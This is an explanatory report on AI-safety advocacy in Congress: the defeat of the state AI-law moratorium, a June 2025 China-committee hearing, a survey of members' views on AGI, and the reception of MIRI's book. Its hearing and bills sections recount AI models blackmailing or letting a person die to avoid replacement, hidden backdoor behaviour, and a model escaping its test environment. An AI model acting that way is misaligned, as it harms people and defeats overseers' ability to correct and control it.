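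The Republican staffers and lobbyists who spoke to Nguyen gave Bannon and Davis all the credit. Jason Van Beek, the chief government affairs officer of the Future of Life Institute, agreed, saying events had gone basically as the two men described. His view carries some weight because his group had campaigned against the moratorium and could have claimed the victory, but it also had reason to give generous credit to new allies on the right. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

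Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times that day. Demand Progress (2025) said its campaigns had moved far more people, 100,000, to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. But Davis's callers were Trump supporters who called within hours of the vote, and he could also reach the president's aides. To a wavering Republican senator, that probably mattered more than a much larger number of messages from progressives over several weeks.

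Transformer gave the advocates more credit, saying that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the coalition-building of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Institute for Law & AI and others. Her stated reasons fit this account. She said on Monday that the current language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection, and on Tuesday that there were "problems with the language." The institute and the advocates had spent Monday pointing out such problems.

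Both explanations could be true. Davis's complaint that the deal was worse than the original could have come from the institute's analysis, though neither Nguyen nor Transformer says whether Davis had seen it. Blackburn might also have heard about the loophole from someone else. Common Sense Media and the Consumer Federation of America criticized the new language the same day, and the music industry had good reason to read it carefully. The safety groups and their lawyers mainly contributed speed. They had a legal analysis within hours of the deal and a network ready to circulate it, when senators had about a day to decide.

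The groups' public claims were fairly modest. Encode's staff biography *Adam Billen* says he "helped defeat" the moratorium. In *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation named governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and lawmakers as the opposition. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize some of these opponents, notably the 260 state legislators. That organizing is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, but no senator is on record crediting either group with changing a vote.

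The industry's explanations also focused on Blackburn and the populists. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse of the deal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an early proponent of the moratorium, complained of a populist movement that even Trump might no longer control. Trade groups said little about tactics and warned that a patchwork of state laws would hurt start-ups and help China. In a 2026 interview, *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass*, Encode's founder argued that the industry had failed to build a coalition because companies, trade associations and the White House could not agree on how much to concede. Anthropic's public dissent supports part of this account, though it is an opponent's view.

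### The reasons senators gave

Blackburn said the provision could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." Hawley called it a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Shoots Down 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulations*. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The Republican dissenters as a group mentioned deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). None of them mentioned extinction or loss of control in these statements.

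The senators' reasons closely match the public arguments of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president, Brad Carson, warned about losing transparency requirements, rules for young people online and protections for artists. This doesn't show who influenced whom, because child-safety groups and musicians were making the same points, and the safety groups had good reason to adopt arguments that worked. PauseAI US's call script is a better test of influence because its warning of mass harm within a few years was unusual. If senators had repeated that warning, it would be evidence that the calls had influenced them. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, wrote that hardly anyone except the podcaster Joe Rogan voiced such fears during the fight.

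He presumed that those fears still mattered in the background, and in one sense they clearly did, since some of the people who organized the opposition worked on AI because they feared a catastrophe. Some on the populist right had related worries. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was blasphemous. Greene and the Freedom Caucus objected to stopping states from regulating AI for ten years while nobody understood what it would do, which is perhaps as close as members of Congress came to the safety groups' main argument. On the day of the vote, though, Davis attacked the moratorium as an "AI amnesty" for companies that would steal copyrighted work, harm children and censor conservatives.

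Transformer called the result a win for opponents of the technology industry rather than for AI safety. It guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have passed. Blackburn's actions support this guess. On Sunday she was willing to block state laws on catastrophic risk for five years as long as children and artists kept their protections, and she withdrew her support when she learned that they might lose them.

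### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption immediately said they would try again. Within two months, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others had pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, according to Woolf. By November 19, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill.

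The same day, the Tech Oversight Project announced in *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025) that the groups behind the July victory were already fighting back, and it reminded senators of the 99 to 1 vote. 5 Calls gave constituents arguments about deepfakes and sexual images of children in *Protect State-Level AI Regulation*. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley, Paul, Newsom and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sanders among the opponents. Revanur later said that the coalition's partners would probably not have found one another without deliberate coordination, and that Encode and allied groups had contributed to it.

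Congress left the moratorium language out of the defense bill in December. There was no separate vote on it, so senators did not have to give reasons, which makes the effect of any one group even harder to judge than in July. The procedure also favored opponents more than it had in July, because a defense bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. The 47 Democrats could have held the bill up without Republican help, although few senators like to block money for the military. Republican leaders had also seen in the July vote how badly the idea divided their party.

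Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This revived Cruz's threat to broadband funding five months after the Senate rejected it. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order did not claim to repeal any, but states might weaken their laws to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of funds.

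### Preemption in late 2026

The coalition succeeded twice in 2025 because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. A governor defending states' rights, a bereaved mother and a group afraid of extinction could all ask a senator to delete the same paragraph. To pass a law on catastrophic risk, they would have to agree on its text, get it through committees in both chambers, find 60 votes in the Senate and persuade the president to sign it. Mowshowitz similarly thought that opponents of a bad bill could fairly use every argument against it, while supporters of a good bill had to explain what it was really for. A reader drew the opposite lesson, that the way to pass a good bill was to add things other people wanted. Coalitions do pass laws that way, but the safety provisions would then be easy to bargain away.

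By the end of November 2026, Congress had neither preempted state AI laws nor passed general safety rules. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were already suing over Colorado's act when the state replaced it in May with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Other states kept regulating, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

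The leading bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they had released a draft that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state protections for minors, general laws and rules for businesses that use AI.

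State laws on the most advanced AI mostly cover these areas. The laws Encode helped pass in California and New York require companies to submit safety plans, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The bill therefore comes close to the narrower preemption that Transformer thought the Senate would have accepted in 2025, although it would also create federal rules, which the moratorium did not. Child-safety groups would have less reason to fight it, so groups concerned with extinction could have fewer allies. Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stronger ones. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves her version's chances there, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

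## An advocacy group's witness at a June 2025 House hearing

On June 25, 2025, six days before the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill, a witness from the AI Policy Network warned a House committee that people could lose control of superintelligence. The committee focuses on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It can investigate and make recommendations but cannot approve bills. The official transcript, House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers all 100 minutes of the hearing and often shows what prompted a member's question.

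The committee had announced a week earlier, in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), that it would examine how the US could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI. It heard three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy; and Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president of government affairs. In the House, the chair's staff normally choose most of the witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses at least one. The chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, said only that the committee had "invited leading voices," so it isn't clear who chose Beall.

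Beall's background suited a committee concerned with national security. He had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-written a report on advanced AI for the State Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*.

### Beall's two races

Beall told the committee that the US was in two races. One was a familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time." He said that prominent scientists feared people might lose control of such systems, and that in the wrong hands and without guardrails they could destroy power grids or create incurable viruses. He grouped his proposals under three headings:

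- **Protect.** The US should keep its technology from China's military. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China the year before.
- **Promote.** The US should deregulate, sell American AI abroad and get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster.
- **Prepare.** Congress should set up a classified program to test AI systems for loss of control and for use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, the US should consider a "narrow dialogue with China" on reducing the danger.

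He later added that Congress also urgently needed to stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through cloud services and to decide when an AI model is too dangerous for a company to publish openly.

Beall had made a stronger case before. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk he gave on May 31, he used the same two races and three headings, but said the US probably needed "a grand bargain with the Chinese" and should prepare for the possibility of nationalizing AI development. In his written testimony, Beall (2025) left out nationalization but said that a treaty might be necessary and that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived." He said neither of these things aloud at the hearing, where he also changed "existential crisis" to "crisis." He asked for a classified testing program in the talk and the spoken statement, but not in the written testimony.

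The two races are hard to separate because the same chips, power plants and research serve both. Deregulating to win the first could therefore speed up the second. Export controls and testing avoid this problem, and they were Beall's most specific requests.

Members could also mistake a warning about superintelligence for a reason to build it first. Rep. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." But he recalled Beall saying that losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had said that a crisis could follow if any nation developed superintelligence, especially a hostile one. Rep. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the US to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably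 set the rules for the rest of the world.

### What members asked, and where they got it

Transformer wrote that members showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz was also encouraged, but noted in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the talk was about beating China. The transcript supports both accounts. Fourteen members asked questions, and four brought up AI escaping control or turning on its users.

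Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, did so before any witness had spoken. He played a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army that had "broken loose from human control," and linked it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. He said AI should not be released until people knew it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to align with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Like Beall in his written testimony, he mentioned AI developers and bunkers, but he attributed the story to a news report from the previous month. When he questioned Clark, he cited an experiment Anthropic had published a week earlier, in which an AI let a man die to avoid being replaced. He also repeated a story about Clark's diary that Clark had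 told him "in a previous meeting."

Rep. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about an Anthropic experiment he had read about in Clark's newsletter. Anthropic had given its Claude model the role of an assistant at a fictional company, along with emails suggesting that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. Dunn asked whether he should worry that his own computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because AI companies did this kind of research and published it, increasingly in partnership with the government. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic had shown that developers could hide such behavior in a model, and that checking one model for it would take a team about a month, to which Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

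Mowshowitz criticized Clark for reassuring members when Anthropic knew the situation was worse than they realized. Clark had himself described the blackmail experiment in his opening statement and said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly. But his reassurance to Dunn depended on companies continuing to publish unflattering results voluntarily. When Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether the law should require outside verification for some high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early because nobody had agreed on the tests. That is a fair objection to requiring tests immediately, but Clark also expected transformative AI by the end of 2026, which would leave Congress little time to act once the tests were ready.

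Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI systems would soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people couldn't control. No witness had mentioned this. He asked how the US could use automated research while keeping it from China. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Moran then asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said it was an AI that could build its own successors, and that the government needed to be testing systems by then. He did not limit the danger to Chinese systems, and Moran said he "absolutely" agreed.

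Beall's clearest effect was on Rep. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, who told him his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. He had used the word "existential" only in the written version, so Tokuda or her staff had probably read it. She asked whether any country, including the US, that lost control of its AI could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers.

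Only Tokuda clearly took her concern from Beall. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn took much of theirs from Anthropic's research, and the transcript confirms that both had met Anthropic's Clark before. The AI Policy Network may have reached some of these members through its lobbyists or private dinners, but it hasn't named its guests. Rep. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about possible conflicts of interest, mentioning colleagues who had worked at Open Philanthropy or in the Biden administration, but nobody asked Beall who funded his group.

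### Bills after the hearing

The only bill Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced together that day, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. Two days later, Moolenaar sent the Commerce Department a plan he had announced earlier in June for competing with China. According to *The US Must Win the AI Race* (2025), his letter discussed the danger of terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction, a different catastrophic risk from the loss of control Beall had described.

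A supporter wrote *YOU get to help the AGI Safety Act in Congress!* to rally people behind a bill that Krishnamoorthi was still drafting. He does not appear to have introduced it.

Moran followed up on June 25, 2026, exactly a year after the hearing, by introducing H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by his office, describes systems that can evade human oversight and accelerate their own development, which is close to what he had asked about. A month later, he and Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a way of shutting down the most powerful systems, and Beall endorsed it.

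These bills show that Moran's interest lasted, but Beall probably didn't start it, since Moran raised automated research first. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) justified the shutdown bill by citing a more recent event, in which an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and hacked into another company. Two members who had not attended the hearing, George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, cited a similar escape when they proposed monitoring AI that does AI research, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Their bill directly addresses Beall's red line, but by 2026 they could have got the idea from many people.

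An Oversight subcommittee invited Beall back to the House in April 2026 for a roundtable. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction," according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The account quotes a think-tank founder who doubted that AI would kill people, and it says Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge.

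### Witnesses at other AI hearings in 2025

A witness seat was rare for these groups. The table lists confirmed witnesses at seven of the year's main hearings on AI.

| Date | Committee and subject | Confirmed witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | House Science subcommittee, DeepSeek | Adam Thierer, R Street Institute |
| May 7 | House Judiciary subcommittee, trade secrets | A researcher from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
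| May 8 | Senate Commerce, competition in AI | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Lisa Su, AMD; Michael Intrator, CoreWeave; Brad Smith, Microsoft |
| May 21 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, AI regulation | Adam Thierer, R Street Institute |
| June 25 | House Select Committee on China, AI rivalry | Thomas Mahnken; Mark Beall; Jack Clark |
| September 17 | House Oversight subcommittee, the future of AI | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings |
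| Late 2025 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, chipmaking equipment | Dean Ball, AI policy writer |

Of these 11 witnesses, only Beall came from the nine groups introduced at the start. Thierer, an early proponent of the moratorium on state laws, appears twice. The groups' count could be higher, because some panels had other witnesses and Congress held more hearings, including *AI in the Everyday* (2025) in June and *AI at a Crossroads*. The China committee held another AI hearing, on Chinese theft of AI technology, but called no witnesses from the groups. Rep. André Carson's opening statement lists witnesses from Brookings, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute.

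Congress could hear about superintelligence from people outside these groups. At the trade secrets hearing, the Georgetown witness quoted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how soon they expected AGI, and argued that the government needed to monitor what such companies were building, according to CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*.

### A survey of every member's statements

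In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026) tried to find out how many members took such predictions seriously. The post appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about AI. The pseudonymous zroe1 had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. zroe1 compared these scores with a separate measure of each member's political ideology. The project cost about $300.

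Claude found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members of Congress. Roughly 20 members, about 4 percent, took AGI seriously, and the author saw no obvious party split among them. *What Washington Says About AGI* names 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. But their concerns differed by party. The author described 14 of the 21 as at least possibly concerned about safety, and only four of those were Republicans. The other seven mostly wanted to beat China, and six of them were Republicans.

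Three of the members most concerned about safety had studied or worked in computing or physics. One was Foster, who had toured the Center for AI Policy's exhibits and had used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. Members like him could have become worried without hearing from an advocate.

The June hearing is a useful check on the survey, whose list seems to include some doubtful cases and leave out some strong ones. The survey's quotations from Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda both come from that morning, and the author admitted that there was very little evidence for including Tokuda. The list also includes Moran and Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, though the survey quotes Burlison only as saying that AI will probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies. It omits Dunn, who asked about blackmail and hidden behavior, and Torres, who spoke openly of a race to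 superintelligence.

One reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* said that language models are poor at giving scores on a scale. The author agreed that the scores were noisy, but had tried to reduce the noise by averaging the scores the model was likely to give instead of taking a single answer. Another reader suggested having separate copies of the model verify the research. The author had checked the quotations in the post, but only a sample of the scores. A reader who worked in policy warned that members of Congress can voice concern about a danger and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

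The journalist Anusha Mathur later did a similar survey for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Mathur sorted 256 members by whether they were positive, critical or mixed about AI in general, and emailed all of them to ask if they agreed. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. About a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group, many after their staff objected that the label was too simple. Even so, nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. This is consistent with the finding that members who take AGI seriously come from both parties, because a member can expect AGI soon and still oppose regulating it.

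The LessWrong survey also has no earlier count to compare with, so it can't show whether the advocacy of 2025 changed anyone's mind. Its list is already out of date, because Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who was not on it, has since joined Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

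## Washington events and briefings for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. Public records connect them with three members of Congress: Senator Mark Kelly, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat. Sherman held up a copy of the book at a congressional hearing in January 2026, and zroe1 said the gesture inspired the survey *What Washington Says About AGI*.

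### Why a research institute published a mass-market book

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe, and it had little to do with Congress. Someone from the same circle of researchers later wrote that "we had mostly ruled out political advocacy," and another replied that too few people were working on the problem to do everything. A MIRI employee said that an ambitious project it ran in 2020 and 2021 produced almost nothing. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) dates the change of strategy to 2024. Since then, MIRI has tried to convince policymakers and the public that the world needs to halt development of the most advanced AI.

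MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI." MIRI did not expect to make money from it, and by December 2025 had spent far more producing and promoting the book than the book had earned. The format also suited MIRI as a charity, because a book that backs no particular bill would not normally count toward its lobbying limit.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the same warning as the other groups, that nobody can guarantee what goals a trained AI system will pursue, but it predicts the result with far more certainty. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, even if the builder is a careful company or the United States. The book calls for every country to stop trying to build it, under an international agreement that governments enforce. MIRI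 put a draft treaty on the book's website and later expanded it. To check compliance, governments would track where AI chips are, make sure nobody was using them for large-scale training, and test what existing models can do.

This was a hard message for Congress in 2025, when even some members who took superintelligence seriously wanted the US to build it first.

### A bookshop and a Semafor evening

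On September 26, Soares discussed the book with Jon Wolfsthal at The Wharf branch of Politics and Prose, a Washington bookshop. Wolfsthal, who had already endorsed the book, is the director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists and advised President Obama on nuclear security. The event was free, with first-come seating, audience questions and a book signing. MIRI (2025) called it a "great event" but did not say how many people came or mention anyone from Congress.

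The following Monday, September 29, the news company Semafor held an evening event on how to keep AI a tool rather than humanity's "final invention." The invitation listed two speakers, Soares and Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The two-hour program included a reception. Semafor did not publish an attendance figure.

In Semafor's account, Kelly's part of the evening was mostly about jobs. *AI could spur millions of layoffs, Kelly warns* (Chalfant, 2025) reported his prediction that millions of people could be laid off by the end of the decade if Congress did not create guardrails and training programs. The article is short and mentions neither extinction nor Soares, but Kelly may have said something about superintelligence that it left out. Burgess Everett, Semafor's congressional bureau chief, interviewed Kelly, so Soares probably had a separate interview. Nobody has said whether the two men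 talked to each other.

There is no public record of who paid for the evening, and the invitation does not name a sponsor. News companies often sell sponsorships for events like this. If MIRI or one of its supporters paid, Soares's appearance mainly shows that they could afford it, whereas if Semafor's editors chose him themselves, they evidently thought his argument deserved a place beside a senator's.

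Mark Kelly's AI proposals show no sign that the evening changed his mind. He had released a plan shortly before it. His office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* warns of 12 million job transitions by 2030 and a steep rise in data centers' electricity use, and asks AI companies to help pay for the consequences. Kelly explained the plan's origins at a March event at Brookings, another Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026). He said that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other technology leaders had each spoken to senators for about five minutes, and then "nothing happened." His office decided to write its own paper and consulted utilities, AI companies and universities.

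When Mark Kelly reached what he called "the safety side," he talked about social media and teenagers. He also wanted military decisions to kill to involve a person, and was working with colleagues on the issue for the next defense bill. He has since previewed a bill to give communities a say in AI infrastructure projects, according to his office's *At American AI Festival, Kelly Previews New Legislation*.

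Mark Kelly came closest to the safety groups' concerns later in 2026, when he criticized Trump for abandoning an executive order on AI. The order would have created a voluntary process for agencies to evaluate some of the most advanced models, according to *Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*, published by Kelly's office. Federal testing was hardly a radical idea by then, since Trump's own AI Action Plan had called for it two months before Kelly and Soares appeared on the same program.

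### Private conversations

In December 2025 MIRI told donors that its private conversations with policymakers had become more productive than a year earlier, and that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI did not name the members or say how many there were, and it gave no dates, hosts or attendance figures for any briefing in Washington. There is no public record of a closed briefing on the book for members or staffers in 2025.

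In the same appeal, MIRI was specific about its dealings with other governments. A Canadian House of Commons committee had just invited its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify, and a UN scientific advisory board had invited its researcher Aaron Scher to speak about verifying agreements on AI. MIRI could probably disclose these invitations more easily than its conversations with members of Congress, who expect private conversations to stay private. MIRI's statement about Congress may well be true, but it comes from a fundraising appeal and is evidence only of attention from an unknown number of members.

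There is also no sign that MIRI sent the book to every congressional office. A supporter suggested that MIRI consider something similar to what the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, once did when it had someone deliver 535 copies of its own book to Congress. Another person replied that such gifts are routine and that many copies end up at Goodwill.

Soares had an easier time reaching people at think tanks. He appeared on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, which studies international affairs. The host, Jon Bateman, called a binding freeze on advanced AI research controversial, but told listeners they might be surprised by the range of prominent people who took Soares seriously.

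### Security officials and Steve Bannon

Some of the book's endorsers could get a hearing in congressional offices where nobody knew MIRI. Besides Wolfsthal, they included Suzanne Spaulding, who once led cybersecurity work at the Department of Homeland Security, and Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general. Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, where Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network had also worked. An aide on a defense committee would probably take a general's recommendation more seriously than an unfamiliar nonprofit's. But endorsing the book did not necessarily mean supporting a worldwide halt, and there is no record of any of the three taking it to a member of Congress.

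Bannon's show, *War Room*, was a possible way to reach Republicans. Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on it the week the book came out, as well as on CNN and ABC News Live. Bannon told his audience the book was "a must read for every person in this nation." Less than three months earlier, the same audience had called senators about the moratorium on state AI laws, and Senator Blackburn had changed sides.

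In June, Bannon's viewers could ask a senator to vote against a particular provision that same night. In September, by contrast, there was no vote on superintelligence and no bill to support, so viewers convinced by the authors had little to ask Congress for. *War Room* was already hostile to superintelligence, so Bannon's praise is poor evidence that the book won over anyone on the right. No Republican member of Congress has publicly linked a position on AI to the interview.

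### Sherman's bill

Sherman made the most direct use of the book of any member. At the January hearing, he complained that AI companies were not really focused on the danger it described, recommended it, and said its title told it all. MIRI (2026) listed his remarks among the book's successes. A supporter called them a clear example of the book working as intended, because someone in power could pick up the book and point to it.

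In late February, Brad Sherman said he was pushing legislation on controlling AI. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, says that Soares was consulted on the bill and uses the book's title to summarize the risk. The bill would authorize federal research grants and set up a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Researchers would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and any other tendency of AI systems to set their own goals. Sherman suggested spending "a few million" dollars on the problem.

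Public credit like this is rare, and the Center for AI Policy could show nothing as strong for its edits to members' bills.

His interest in the subject is much older than the book. Sherman (2007), in *Engineered Intelligence*, told a conference on health technology that the creation of an intelligence beyond that of human beings, by computer engineers or bioengineers, was "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons." He also described how intelligent computers could help design still more intelligent ones. His office updated the posted text in 2013, so some of the wording may be later than the speech. He later chaired a hearing on genetic and other modification of human beings, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008). His office says that in a UCLA commencement speech he revisited a warning about AI that he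 had first given there 21 years before.

The bill resembles these speeches more than the book. The 2007 speech was subtitled "Creating a Successor Species," and the page on the bill compares the arrival of advanced AI to the Neanderthals' meeting with our ancestors. The bill's emphasis on self-awareness also seems to be Sherman's own. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what goals a system pursues, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the system is self-aware.

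Sherman also rejected the book's main conclusion. On the page that credits Soares, he noted that the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had never happened and that no future pause was likely. A House speech in the Congressional Record (2023), apparently also by Sherman, argued that six months would accomplish little after the country had wasted at least 23 years. MIRI welcomed the bill as a sign that policymakers were starting to recognize the danger, but repeated that the world needed international coordination.

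Soares probably influenced some details of the bill, and the book may have affected its timing. Sherman announced the bill five months after the book came out, but he had worried about the subject for at least 18 years. His office also cited predictions by Altman and others that AI would surpass human intelligence within a few years, which were a good reason to act even without the book. A participant in an online discussion of the hearing said that several groups worried about extinction had been in contact with Sherman's office in recent years. Others had never heard of his interest, and one called this "a major dropped ball" because an advocate who had spent time with members of Congress might have found him years earlier.

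Sherman tried again in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion that the government should work with AI companies on research to control the same tendencies his bill lists. A second Sherman amendment, also titled *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would widen a definition to cover AI that could cause a widespread loss of human control. It isn't clear whether the House adopted either one.

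### The briefing for Sanders

In its March 2026 newsletter, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares had joined other researchers to brief Sanders, the Vermont independent, on the dangers of superintelligence. The newsletter doesn't give a date, but outsiders can confirm the meeting because Sanders released a video of it. A two-minute excerpt spread widely on Twitter, and MIRI posted a nine-minute version. By publishing the video, Sanders showed that he wanted other people to hear what the researchers had told him.

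On April 30 he hosted an online forum called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation." He compared the treaty he wanted to Cold War nuclear weapons agreements, and said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. Coming from a sympathetic senator, that is a discouraging assessment of the previous year's advocacy. It doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Policy Institute's count of over 30 members who had publicly engaged with such topics, since a member can raise a danger in a speech without the Senate debating how to respond.

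In September Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described this as the first such call by a prominent American politician. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on the proposal later that month.

Sanders's proposals are much closer to MIRI's than Sherman's are, and the sequence of a briefing by the authors, a forum on a treaty and then a ban suggests that the authors may have influenced him. But zroe1's January survey had already counted Sanders among the members who took AGI seriously, so they probably did not introduce him to the subject. Other researchers also took part in the briefing, and ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute were asking for a prohibition too. The authors may have convinced him that nothing short of a ban would be enough,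 or they may have strengthened a view he already held, but the public record doesn't show which.

### Doubts about so absolute a message

By MIRI's own account, some journalists called the book a must-read while others dismissed it. Clara Collier, who reviewed it in the magazine *Asterisk*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with premises they did not fully explain. She thought they had reached the same conclusions about modern AI as they had in 2008 about very different systems. She also suggested that AI trained on human writing might absorb human values, which would weaken their case.

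A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the argument had never depended on how developers built the AI. The employee said that any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI would be very hard to make safe, and that growing such systems instead of designing them made this even harder. The employee added that the book's online supplement had already addressed Collier's point about human writing. Another critic objected that the employee was defending an easier claim than the one in the title. The critic said an AI might be unsafe without killing everyone, or might defeat humanity and then agree to a compromise. The employee denied any difference between the two positions and warned people not to rely too much on what they could imagine.

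The objection matters in Congress because only near-certain extinction makes it reasonable to demand that every country stop building superintelligence. If superintelligence would merely be dangerous, testing and security rules might be enough, and members already had bills for those. A member who accepts most of the argument but doubts the last step can easily end up supporting research, as Sherman did.

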